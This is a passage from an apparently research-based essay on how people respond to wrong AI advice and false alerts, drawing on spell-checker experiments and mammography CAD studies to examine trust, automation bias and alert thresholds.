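Without payment, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. On balance, about 34 of those points came from questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer, and 20 from questions they would otherwise have got right. The advice displaced most of their right answers, though many of those were probably tentative, given how low confidence was without AI.

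Payment helped somewhat by doubling the share of right answers among people who saw the advice and making them more willing to decline to answer. It also made people consult the AI less often when they had the choice, on 4.53 of six questions instead of 5.27 in one experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken payment's effect on willingness to decline, but found no significant sign of this in three experiments.

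Paid participants who saw the advice lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, while those who didn't see it lost less than one cent. Answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right, but they were right on about 15% of the questions they answered.

The researchers argue that people's deference cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants had little way of knowing this. Three more advanced models that the researchers tried often answered five of the six questions correctly. A person who had found chatbots reliable on simple facts could reasonably have expected the same here. The experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do when people expect it to be right, but they don't show that this expectation was unreasonable.

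These experiments also compared separate groups, and participants gave no answer before seeing the advice. The results therefore can't show whether the people who abandoned a right answer for a wrong one were those who had been least sure of it.

Doctors have also shown high confidence after wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. The dermatologists in the melanoma study, by contrast, became less confident when the AI contradicted them. The results may differ because the figure for general practitioners includes cases in which the doctor was already wrong and the advice agreed. The dermatologists also grew more confident in such cases, from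 62.3% to 69.8%.

### From advice to alerts

In advice experiments, the adviser answers every question, whereas an alerting tool marks only some items. Participants also give a first answer before the advice arrives, so they have already examined and judged every item. These experiments can therefore show how an alert might settle a doubt the user already has, but not what happens when an alert draws attention to an item the user overlooked.

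Giving a first answer may also make people more resistant to advice, since they now have a position to defend. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a condition closer to an alert, in which people decided whether two faces matched and then saw AI advice on only some trials. Compared with when they made errors, they were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they rightly accepted advice. The researchers concluded that people are sceptical of advice that contradicts a judgement they have already made. But people rated their confidence after the advice, so the ratings don't show whether those it misled had been unsure beforehand.

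Wrong advice corresponds to a false alert only when the person thinks an item is harmless and the adviser calls it a target. Both skin studies suggest that people are more willing to switch from "harmless" to "target" than the other way, at least when missing a target could be dangerous. An average over all wrong advice could therefore understate how often people accept false alerts in cancer screening. The reverse might be true in proofreading, where a needless change and a missed error do similar harm.

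Advice can also supply an answer that the person had not thought of. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle was has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's suggestion. A writer who sees a red line under "preventive" still has the original word, and may have no replacement in mind. A bare alert may therefore be less persuasive than the advice in the film experiments, while a spell-checker that suggests "preventative" is more like that advice.

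The most important difference is how often the tool's message is right. In the table of 1,000 questions, the adviser was right 80% of the time whichever answer it gave, so taking its advice when unsure was a good rule. An alerting tool can be just as accurate overall, yet most of its alerts can be false when targets are rare. By the odds rule, accepting such an alert is still sensible if the user's doubt already accounts for how rare targets are. It is a mistake if the user is unsure only because the item looks odd, and has forgotten that nearly all odd-looking items are harmless.

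## Trust earned on hard items and carried over to errors

A user's response to an alert may also depend on what the tool did earlier. Suppose a spell-checker underlines "stationary" in a letter about envelopes. The writer had missed the error, sees that the word should be "stationery", and concludes that the checker is better at catching errors than they are. Later, the checker underlines "preventive", which is spelled correctly. The writer is unsure about the word and would have left it alone, but changes it because the checker was right last time.

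According to the carry-over hypothesis, trust that a tool earns on one kind of item makes people accept its alerts on another kind. For this to happen, the user must notice that the tool caught something they would have missed, decide it is more skilled than they are, and then rely on that opinion when the tool wrongly flags an item they are unsure about.

It is usually sensible to trust a tool more after seeing it succeed, since a checker that keeps catching misspelled rare words is probably good at rare words. The inference fails when the tool's skill on one kind of item is a poor guide to its skill on another. Gadala's thesis describes a checker with a good method for finding confused homophones, such as "stationary" and "stationery", but a small dictionary. Writers would come to trust it because it caught homophones, and it would then flag correct words that were missing from its dictionary.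 If both kinds of flag look the same, writers can't easily tell which ones to trust.

### What the spelling experiment shows about trust

One puzzling result of Gadala's experiment was that better spellers spoiled as many correct words as weaker ones. Gadala suggests that the checker's "successful highlighting of difficult mistakes" may have led the better spellers to trust it enough to accept some of its false flags. She presents this as one possibility among many, and the experiment did not test it.

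Her evidence comes from a questionnaire in which participants rated their agreement with "I trust this tool" on a five-point scale after using each of the checker's two settings. The more sensitive setting caught more of the difficult homophone errors, and the 20 better spellers trusted it significantly more than the other setting (p = 0.038). Across all 47 participants, the difference in trust was not significant. Among those who preferred one setting, 10 of the 15 better spellers chose the more sensitive one, compared with 9 of the 23 weaker spellers.

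This is weak support. Gadala compared trust, perceived reliability and annoyance separately for better and weaker spellers, which makes six comparisons. If they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. Participants also rated their trust after editing. Someone who had accepted several false flags as correct would naturally rate the checker well, so accepting the flags could have caused the trust rather than resulted from it.

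The hypothesis also doesn't fit well with the model in the same thesis. Gadala drew flowcharts of how a reader would respond to a flag and noted where the response would probably change the reader's trust. In the flowcharts, a flag on a word the reader knows is misspelled strengthens trust, and a flag on a word the reader knows is correct weakens it. They show no change for words the reader is unsure about, presumably because that reader can't tell whether the flag was right.

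Her data would allow a partial test of carry-over. Sixteen correct words across the four passages were falsely flagged under both settings, and each participant saw eight of them under each setting. If carry-over occurred, the better spellers should have changed more of these words under the setting they trusted more. Only the checker's record would differ between the settings, since the words and flags would be the same.

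The result would still be hard to interpret, because the sensitive setting also produced more false flags, which might have reduced trust. Also, the 20 better spellers made only 160 decisions about these words under each setting. If they changed about a quarter of them, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

### How a user learns that the tool was right

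A tool's success builds trust only if the user notices it, which is difficult on hard items. A writer who can't spell "bourgeois", for example, doesn't know whether a spell checker is right to flag it.

Sometimes the user recognises the target as soon as the tool points it out, as with "stationary". Such an item was easy to overlook but not hard to judge, because the writer knew the difference between "stationary" and "stationery" and had not looked closely. Catching it shows that the checker can direct attention to the right place, but this is weak evidence that it can settle a question the writer would still find difficult after looking.

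In medical images, even experts often fail to recognise a target that the tool has correctly marked. Gadala cites a 2008 colon-scan study by Taylor and colleagues in which the tool correctly marked 89.5% of polyps but readers detected an average of only 51%. Readers therefore missed at least 38% of all polyps despite a correct mark. In a 2005 mammography study, readers did not recall patients for 22% of the cancers that the tool had correctly marked, and they were more likely to dismiss a mark if they had been confident in their first decision.

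Many of the tool's correct alerts must have looked false to those readers. These alerts may therefore have reduced their trust in the tool, whereas the carry-over hypothesis requires correct alerts to increase it.

Users may also learn later whether an alert was correct. A woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests, and if the reader sees the results, they learn whether the prompt was right. This feedback should reduce unwarranted trust, because most of the prompts that readers act on in screening turn out to be false. Proofreaders are rarely told that a word they changed, such as "preventive", was already correct.

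Finally, users may accept an alert because they see the tool as an authority. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that people gave more weight to advice from an expert than to advice from a novice. A tool's reputation could also make people accept its alerts, but this would not be trust carried over from hard items, because the tool need not have caught anything for that user.

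Reputation also seems to have less influence once people have used a tool for a while. Gadala describes a luggage-screening experiment in which either a person or a machine gave participants advice that was right 70% of the time. When the researchers described both as experts, participants at first relied on them equally, but by the last block of trials they relied less on the machine. In Gadala's own experiment, people who said they generally trusted spell-checkers tended to trust the sensitive setting less than other participants did, perhaps because they had expected more of it.

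### Judging a tool without the answers

Without feedback, people need some other way to judge a tool. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who knew nothing about a model's accuracy relied on it more if it agreed with them on the items they felt sure of. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which reuses data from one of their experiments, reports that they varied the model's agreement with participants and its accuracy separately, setting each at either 80% or 50%.

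Agreement on items the user is sure about is a reasonable test of whether a tool works at all, but it is much weaker evidence about doubtful items, where the tool may be far less accurate. Such agreement could also explain misplaced trust more simply than the carry-over hypothesis does. Writers could come to trust a checker because it flags "teh" and "recieve", even if it never catches anything they would have missed.

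Users may also mistake false alerts for successes. Suppose a writer sees 40 flags on doubtful words, half of them correct. The writer accepts 15 of the 20 correct flags and 10 of the 20 false ones. With no way to check, the writer believes the tool was right on 25 of the 40 words, or 63%, when it was right on 20. If this makes the writer more trusting, they might accept 18 correct flags and 15 false ones among the next 40. The tool now appears right 83% of the time, although it is no more accurate.

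In this example, trust can grow without a real success on a hard item, because the writer counts each false alert they accept as a success for the tool. An experimenter would still find that people with high trust accept more false alerts, as the carry-over hypothesis predicts, so this correlation alone can't show where the trust came from.

### Obvious errors and hidden ones

Successes seem to affect trust less than errors do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey asked people to supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults and recommended how to manage them. They varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or the second. Failures affected people's trust in the aid, and their tendency to follow it uncritically, more than correct recommendations did.

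Gadala reviews research that points the same way. In a model that Neville Moray and colleagues fitted to experimental data, trust falls sharply after an error or disagreement and then recovers slowly, with recent errors counting most. Trust eventually settles slightly below the tool's actual reliability. This counts against the idea that a few impressive catches create lasting excess trust, at least when people can see the tool's errors.

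Gadala cites work by Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann in which trust fell faster when an aid failed on easier tasks. This reaction makes sense if people assume that a tool that can't do easy things can't do hard ones either. But software can fail on something obvious to a person and still do well on something the person finds difficult. A grammar checker that mistakes the name "Bales" for a plural may be excellent at spotting misspelled medical terms.

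In a 1999 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, 84% of students chose not to rely on an automated aid. This was true even of students who had learned that it performed far better than they did. Many explained their decision by pointing to errors they were confident the aid had made.

These results make it less likely that successes on hard items cause much of the problem. They also suggest another way a tool could keep trust it doesn't deserve. Users seldom discover that an alert on a doubtful item was false, so such errors would not reduce their trust in the tool, whether or not its successes on hard items had impressed them.

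This explanation and carry-over would require different remedies. If impressive catches created the excess trust, a designer might remind users that skill at finding homophones is little evidence of skill with rare words. If hidden errors preserved the trust, users would need to learn which accepted flags were wrong.

### How far trust spreads

The carry-over hypothesis assumes that people form a general opinion of a tool and apply it to different kinds of items. Some evidence suggests that they generalise in this way across separate tools. In a flight simulation, Keller and Rice (2010) had people monitor gauges with several automated aids. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable ones, as if all the aids were a single system. Researchers call this system-wide trust.

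If people fail to distinguish between separate aids, they might also fail to distinguish between two functions of the same spell-checker. But in that experiment, the bad aids lowered people's opinion of the good one. For trust to carry over, good performance in one area would have to lead people to accept errors in another. Errors affect trust more than successes do, so the two effects may not be equally strong.

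Alberdi and colleagues suggest that with experience, users may come to trust a tool's prompts highly for some types of case and very little for others. This should be easier when the types look different and users can find out which prompts were right. A mammogram reader, for example, might learn that prompts on small calcium deposits deserve more weight than prompts on masses. This is harder for the writer with the small-dictionary checker, because the underline doesn't show which part of the software produced it.

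### Trust does not always lead to acceptance

Whether people accept a tool's false alerts seems to depend on how much they trust the tool compared with themselves, so a tool that has earned too much trust may not get more of its false alerts accepted. In a route-planning experiment that Gadala describes, the difference between people's trust in the automated planner and their self-confidence helped predict whether they used it. When a tool catches a writer's mistake, it could change both by making the writer see the tool as more skilled and feel less skilled themselves.

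Yet people don't always rely more on a tool they consider more reliable than themselves. Gadala reports a study by Kees van Dongen and Peter-Paul van Maanen in which participants thought an aid was 30% more reliable than they were, but when they disagreed with it, they relied on it no more often than on themselves.

*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (2025) also found that trust had little influence on what people said they saw. Participants in the experiment received advice from talking faces made with deepfake technology, and they rated some faces as more trustworthy than others. Trust based on a face may be weaker than trust based on a record of correct answers, so this result does not rule out carry-over.

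People can also depend on a tool they don't trust. Alberdi and colleagues argue that users may rely on a tool more than usual when a case is very uncertain and they have no better information, even if they doubt the tool's reliability. They report evidence of this in mammogram readers faced with cancers that were difficult to detect. Uncertainty about a hard item could therefore be enough to explain why someone accepts a false alert on it. To support carry-over, a study would have to show that the tool's earlier successes increased acceptance beyond the effect of this uncertainty.

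### A run of correct suggestions in a mammography study

The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues seems at first to show trust carrying over to errors. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories that describe findings and guide follow-up. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The suggestions were correct for all 10 mammograms in the training set but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

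| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Almost 80% | Less than 20% |
| Experienced (more than 15 years on average) | 82% | 45.5% |

The training set could well have given the radiologists too high an opinion of the system. Suppose someone initially considers every level of accuracy equally likely. After seeing 10 correct suggestions out of 10, they should give the next one an 11/12 chance of being right, or about 92%. The system was right on 70% of the remaining mammograms, so a radiologist could have trusted it too much without making any mistake in reasoning, provided they recognised that the first 10 suggestions were correct.

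But every radiologist saw the correct run, so the study can't show whether they would have followed fewer wrong suggestions if the system had made errors from the start. They may have trusted the system because they had heard that AI was accurate, or started from the suggested category and not moved far enough from it.

The training mammograms were also not chosen for difficulty. Carry-over requires the tool to succeed where the user would have failed, and experienced radiologists may have needed no help with most of the first 10. Kim and colleagues' brain aneurysm study has the same limitation, since all of its radiologists saw five correct AI findings before they began.

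The drop from 82% to 45.5% also probably overstates the harm that the wrong suggestions did, because right suggestions probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. If experienced radiologists would have read 65% of the mammograms correctly without help, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and right ones raised it by 17. Some of the wrong suggestions may have been false reassurances rather than false alerts.

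Sánchez (2026) is similarly cautious in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The review, which appraised an automation-bias experiment in mammography among other studies, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### An experiment that could isolate carry-over

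To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to vary a tool's early successes while keeping the later false alerts the same. They could start with the spelling test described earlier, in which participants rate their confidence in each word a week before they see any flags.

The researchers would use the results to pick out words that each person had spelled correctly but felt unsure about. They would later include those words, correctly spelled, in a passage for that person to edit.

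In the first half of the main session, one group would use a checker that caught difficult homophone errors, and another would use one that caught the same number of obvious typing errors. Both checkers would make equally few mistakes. The researchers would confirm each correct catch so that both groups knew the checker had been right. They would also ask about trust at this point, before the false flags under study could affect the answers.

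In the second half, the checker would falsely flag a random half of each person's doubtful words in both groups and leave the rest unmarked. Suppose both groups changed 20% of the unmarked words, but the group that had seen difficult catches changed 50% of the flagged words and the other group changed 40%. The false flags would have raised the error rate by 30 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. The extra 10 points would be the effect of the earlier successes on hard items.

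Even that result would not show that the participants were unreasonable, since someone who has seen a checker catch difficult homophone errors might sensibly expect it to handle rare words well too. The researchers could tell half of each group that one program checked homophones and a separate, less reliable program checked rare words. If seeing the difficult catches still made those people more likely to accept false flags on rare words, they would be trusting the second program because the first had performed well.

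The experiment should also include false flags on words that participants were sure they could spell. If the checker's earlier successes led participants to accept more false flags on words they doubted, but hardly any more on words they were sure of, that would fit the idea that trust matters mainly when a decision is close. If acceptance rose equally on both, participants might have become more willing to defer to the checker on everything.

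Such a study would need far more people than Gadala's 47. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, each of the two main groups would need roughly 130 people. This assumes that each person judges 10 flagged and 10 unflagged doubtful words, and that the true effect of a flag varies between people with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Testing whether the explanation about separate programs changed the effect would take even more people.

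## When users reject false alerts

People sometimes make fewer errors on items a tool falsely marks than they make on the same items without the tool. A University of Nottingham study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 found this effect. The study is the strongest evidence so far against the view that false alerts push unsure users into error.

In the experiment described in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI system, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

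| Cases | Right decision | Median reader right without AI | Median reader right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 normal cases with false prompts | Pass | 21% | 39% |
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Recall | 71% | 39% |

The median number of right answers rose from three to between five and six on the falsely prompted cases, and fell from ten to between five and six on the missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives p-values of 0.004 for the improvement and 0.002 for the decline. If the researchers used the exact version of their test, at least nine of the ten readers improved on the falsely prompted cases and all ten got worse on the missed cancers.

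Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' scepticism about flagged findings was reasonably well calibrated. That seems generous, since the median reader still called back eight or nine of the 14 healthy women.

### Why false recalls fell

These normal cases were very hard. Readers working alone recalled 79% of them, compared with about 19% of the falsely prompted normal cases in the British CAD trial. A false prompt can add an error only where the reader would otherwise have passed the case, and the median reader passed just three of the 14. Suppose that seeing the AI's output made readers reverse three decisions in ten, whichever way they had first gone. They would correct about 3.3 of their 11 errors and spoil about 0.9 of their three right answers, which would leave them with 5.4 right. That is almost exactly the observed result, with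 no skill at spotting false prompts. (The same rule would leave about eight right answers on the missed cancers, so it can't explain all of that decline.)

The scores may also have made some prompts reassuring. The system displayed any region that scored 10% or more. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored 35% and one 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader who thought cancer was more likely than not could have found a score of 35% reassuring. Two-thirds of the test cases had cancer, so 35% was low for that set. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, 35% would be alarming if it were a true probability.

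Readers may also have been reassured by what the AI left unmarked. A reader who recalled a healthy woman in the first round because of a shadow in one breast might drop that worry when the AI marked only a speck in the other, and dismiss the speck as well. The study would count this as a better decision on a falsely prompted case, although the decision improved because the AI had not marked the shadow. The large fall on missed cancers suggests that the lack of a mark did reassure these readers. Another eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also suggests this. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, AI helped them give more of their attention to suspicious areas, which presumably left less for the rest of the breast.

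Every reader assessed the cases first without AI and then with it. With AI, readers recalled 61% of the healthy women, down from 79%, and 39% of the women whose cancers the AI missed, down from 71%. Both rates would also have fallen if readers had become stricter about whom to recall by the second round. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would show whether this happened.

The eye-tracking results do little to decide between these explanations, because a 0.02-second difference in fixation time is weak evidence about how readers reached a decision. Taib and colleagues report that readers' fixations on falsely prompted cases were shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall quotes their view that this indicates a "quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts, but AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers.

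The study shows that false prompts need not increase false recalls, even among hard cases, though readers may not have recognised the prompts as false.

### The cry-wolf effect

Users might also reject false alerts because they have seen too many of them. In what researchers call the "cry wolf" effect, frequent false alarms make people respond less, or more slowly, to all alarms, including true ones. These users reject false alerts without being any better at recognising them.

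Responding less to alerts can be sensible. In the earlier table of 1,000 items, the tool gave 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. A user with no other information who ignores them all avoids about 50 false alarms but misses 9 targets. That is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, as it usually is in cancer screening.

The effect depends on users knowing the alarms are false. Kunar's novices, who received no feedback, accepted false boxes about as often when most boxes were false as when most were correct. Gadala's participants did not find the spell-checker significantly less reliable at the setting with more false flags.

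Telling people a tool's false-alarm rate affects how they judge its alerts. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, the stated rate varied between 5% and 95%, and the radiologists took it into account when the system reported cancer. They were still not sceptical enough, and overestimated the chance of cancer.

In practice, radiologists reject nearly all CAD marks. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. The recall rate in that study still rose from 6.5% to 7.7% after the clinic introduced CAD, and the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. Most women have no cancer and many have several marks, so a tool can influence many decisions even when readers dismiss all but a few of its marks.

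### Correct prompts that radiologists dismissed

Distinguishing cry-wolf behaviour from good judgement requires looking at how people respond to correct alerts on targets they had missed. *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports figures on this that Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago presented at a 2006 radiology conference. Eight radiologists rated 300 cases, including 66 patients with 69 cancers, and then rated them again after checking the CAD marks. They dismissed 70% of the correct marks.

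The 30% acceptance rate for correct marks almost certainly covers only cancers the radiologists had missed on their own, because they found 58% of all cancers alone and 64% with CAD. If the accepted marks account for that six-point gain, each radiologist had missed about 14 cancers that CAD marked, then accepted the marks on about four and dismissed about ten.

The same radiologists were far more dismissive of false marks. CAD placed about two on each case, or roughly 470 on the 234 normal cases. Recalls among these cases rose from 76 to 85, about one extra recall for every 50 false marks. The radiologists were therefore around 15 times as likely to act on a correct mark as on a false one, so they had not stopped paying attention to the tool.

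It is also not clear that the radiologists were "too hasty", as the headline put it. By these estimates, each radiologist dismissed about ten correct marks and 460 false ones, so a dismissed mark had roughly a 2% chance of being on a cancer. More than a fifth of the patients in the study had cancer. In ordinary screening, where 0.6% do, the chance would be nearer one in 2,000. Reconsidering all those marks would find some cancers, but it would also lead to many healthy women being recalled.

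Studies of chest X-rays disagree about how often doctors dismiss correct marks. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* cites an experiment in which readers rejected 46 of 59 correct marks on lung tumours they had missed, and suggests that inexperience with the software may have been one reason. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors accepted 78 of 117 correct marks. They were more likely to reject correct marks on lesions that were hard to see, accepting 55% of those on obscure lesions compared with 74% on distinct ones.

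### Subtle cancers and false alarms treated alike

A much larger study shows how poorly people can discriminate among doubtful items. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used 45,602 past mammograms, after exclusions, from two NHS centres. Normally two people read each mammogram, and some recalls go to arbitration, where further readers make the final decision. In the AI version, the system replaced the second reader, and pairs of arbiters could see the regions it had marked.

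The study followed the women for 39 months, so it could count cancers that the original screening had missed, including interval cancers (which cause symptoms before the next screening) and those found at the next round.

| Group | Recalled by the first reader or the AI | Still recalled after arbitration | Share of recalls overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 11.8% | 3.2% | 73% |
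| Cancers found at that screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 7% |
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 73% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% | 76% |

Arbiters rejected most of the false recalls and upheld recalls for nearly all the cancers that had been clear enough to find at the time. But they overruled recalls for the subtler cancers as often as recalls of healthy women. They avoided false alerts on doubtful cases only by rejecting most alerts on those cases, including correct ones.

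Some of these rejections were reasonable given what the arbiters saw. They overruled the AI on 93 cancer cases it had recalled, and experts had recorded the cancer's true location in 84 of them. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters were right to reject the alert even though the woman had cancer. In the other 48, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 cases, and the arbiters said these images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of those.

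People may also hold AI alerts to a higher standard than a colleague's. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial of 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed every flagged examination before deciding on a recall. They recalled 14.2% of the examinations flagged by radiologists and only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. They found cancer in 3.4% of the first group of recalls and 22% of the second. That works out to about five cancers for every 1,000 radiologist flags and ten for every 1,000 AI flags, so the AI's flags did not deserve the harsher treatment, even though the 22% may be high because radiologists recalled only the most convincing ones.

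*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this scepticism by random assignment. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked, and all the marks looked alike. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the reviewer would reach the right decision were about twice as high if that reading had come from the AI rather than a radiologist. Reviewers corrected the AI's errors in 19.1% of readings when they knew the marks came from an AI and 13.6% when they did not.

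Their scepticism also led reviewers to dismiss real cancers. They rejected 13 that a first reader had found, all of them marked by the AI. Yet they still accepted many false marks. The AI alone correctly passed 71.5% of normal breasts. Adding a reviewer raised this to 79.5%, still below the 83.6% for cases that a radiologist had marked first.

### When a prompt lowers suspicion

The most skilled readers in the British trial did slightly worse on some correctly marked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that the many false prompts had taught these readers not just to ignore prompts, but to instinctively become less suspicious of a faintly suspicious feature when it was marked.

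By the odds rule, a prompt should lower suspicion only if the tool marks harmless features of that kind more often than cancers that look the same. If it marked 60% of faint harmless features and 40% of faint cancers, a reader who started at 50% should drop to 40%. Frequent false prompts alone do not justify lowering suspicion. If the tool marks 60% of both, its prompts are not evidence either way, and a reader who counts them as evidence against cancer, instead of ignoring them, has overcorrected.

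If the same rule applied to harmless features, skilled readers would accept false alerts less often than they would make errors without prompts, which would fit the Nottingham result. But the evidence for the rule comes only from correct prompts on cancers, and distraction could also explain that evidence. In addition, false prompts raised suspicion across all readers in the trial.

### What makes rejection more likely

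Whether users reject a false alert seems to depend most on how easily they can recognise it as false. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, reviewers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcium deposits, 46% on small ones and 21% on benign masses. Large deposits are usually easy to recognise as harmless, while a benign mass can look much like a cancer.

A second possible explanation is that reviewers considered how often the AI was right about each type of finding. Its marks on large calcium deposits were all false, but 92 of its 121 marks on masses were correct, so reviewers had good reason to accept a mark on a mass. They had read a summary of the system's common failures beforehand, which may have helped them. They still trusted marks on small deposits too much, accepting more than half of the false ones even though only 16 of the 121 marks on small deposits were correct.

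The number of false alerts has a less predictable effect. Nishikawa's radiologists saw about two false marks per case and dismissed nearly all of them. Ciatto and colleagues used a tool that placed 2.8 marks on each case, and recalls rose for all 19 radiologists, though the study's counting rule meant that recalls could not fall. More alerts do take more time to reject. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, although the heavily prompted cases may also have been more complicated.

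Skill helps users reject false alerts when it lets them identify the marked item. In a study by Kim and colleagues, false aneurysm findings did not sway the most experienced radiologists, presumably because they knew what a harmless vessel loop looks like. General experience is less reliable. Sánchez reports that in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced readers were right only 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, barely better than beginners.

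That study and the Nottingham one both tested experienced mammogram readers but got opposite results. The displays may explain part of the difference. Dratsch's system proposed a complete answer for each mammogram, and its first ten answers were correct. The Nottingham system marked a region and gave a score, sometimes as low as 10, which left the reader to decide what the mark meant.

Where a mark appears can also make users doubt it. A mammogram usually shows each breast from two angles. Radiologists in Nishikawa's study were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in both views but CAD had marked it in only one. They may have taken the missing second mark as evidence that the first was false.

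## Choosing which items a tool should flag

A designer who can't make a tool more accurate can still choose which items it flags by moving the alerting threshold for every item or only for some. When a person makes the decisions, the best threshold depends on how alerts change them. It would depend only on the tool's own errors and their consequences if the tool decided by itself.

Suppose a lower threshold would add 100 alerts on doubtful items, 20 of them on targets and 80 on non-targets. A tool that acted on its own alerts would catch 20 more targets and take 80 false actions, such as recalling a healthy woman. But the user would have caught 12 of those targets anyway, and catches 16 once the tool marks them. The user would also have acted on 8 of the non-targets without alerts, and acts on 32 with them. The alerts therefore add only 4 caught targets and 24 false acceptances. Their value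 is:

extra targets caught × cost of a miss − extra false acceptances × cost of a false action

The table gives the result if a false action costs 1.

| Cost of a miss | Value if the tool acts alone | Value if the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −40 | −16 |
| 5 | +20 | −4 |
| 10 | +120 | +16 |

The same alerts do harm if a miss is twice as bad as a false action, as it might be in proofreading, but help if a miss is ten times as bad, as it might be in cancer screening. If a miss is five times as bad, a tool working alone should raise these alerts, but the user does better without them.

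The threshold can also be lower for the user and tool together than for the tool alone. If the user dismissed more of the false alerts, so that the 100 alerts added 6 caught targets and 12 false acceptances, the alerts would be worthwhile once a miss was more than twice as bad as a false action. For the tool alone, a miss would have to be more than four times as bad. The two thresholds are equal only if an alert is as likely to change the user's decision on a target as on a non-target.

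The designer also has to consider how flags affect users' decisions on other items. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm that responds to the faintest smoke. It might go off so often that people ignore it, and more of them might die than with a less sensitive alarm. They also cite a 2001 study by Zheng and colleagues in which more false prompts led mammogram readers to miss more signs of cancer in areas without prompts.

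A high rate of false alerts can be the right choice. In the cockpit study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The study concluded that systems prone to misses did more harm than systems prone to false alarms.

### One spell-checker at two settings

Gadala and colleagues designed their spell-checker experiment to test whether the best threshold depends on the user and the task. They did not predict which setting would suit whom, because there were plausible arguments on both sides. For example, novice drivers overlook more dangers than experts, so they might need a more sensitive collision warning. But novices might also brake suddenly at false warnings, so a less sensitive one might be safer for them. In rain, the safer setting for each group could be the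 opposite of the one that is safer in dry weather.

The 47 participants edited an easy and a difficult passage at each setting. The sensitive setting added as many false flags as correct ones, and on average the setting made little difference. Participants left an average of 6.8 errors in the easy passages at the sensitive setting and 7.5 at the specific one. In the difficult passages, they left 11.6 and 12.0. Differences between individual participants were larger than these averages show.

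| | Easy passages | Difficult passages |
|---|---|---|
| Better editors | 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting | Almost no difference |
| Weaker editors | Fewer errors with the specific setting | Fewer errors with the sensitive setting |

The better editors could presumably use the extra correct flags on easy passages and dismiss most of the extra false ones. Gadala and colleagues suggest that some words in the difficult passages were so hard that even these editors couldn't tell whether a flag was right.

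Gadala and colleagues tested in four ways whether the best setting depended on ability and difficulty together, using two measures of ability and two ways of counting errors. Three results were significant and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The evidence is weaker for the simpler claim that the best setting for a given type of passage depends on ability. Only one of eight tests of that claim was significant (p = 0.040).

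That one test defined ability by the number of errors people made in the experiment itself, which could produce the pattern by chance. Error counts on the easy passages varied more at the sensitive setting, so a person who happened to do well there was especially likely to count as a better editor. The separate dictation test avoids this problem and gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). The 30% figure also relies on the editing measure, so it may be too high.

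These counts weight a missed misspelling and a spoiled correct word equally. If one setting gave a person fewer misses but more spoiled words, weighting the two errors differently could reverse which setting was better for that person.

### Letting users choose the threshold

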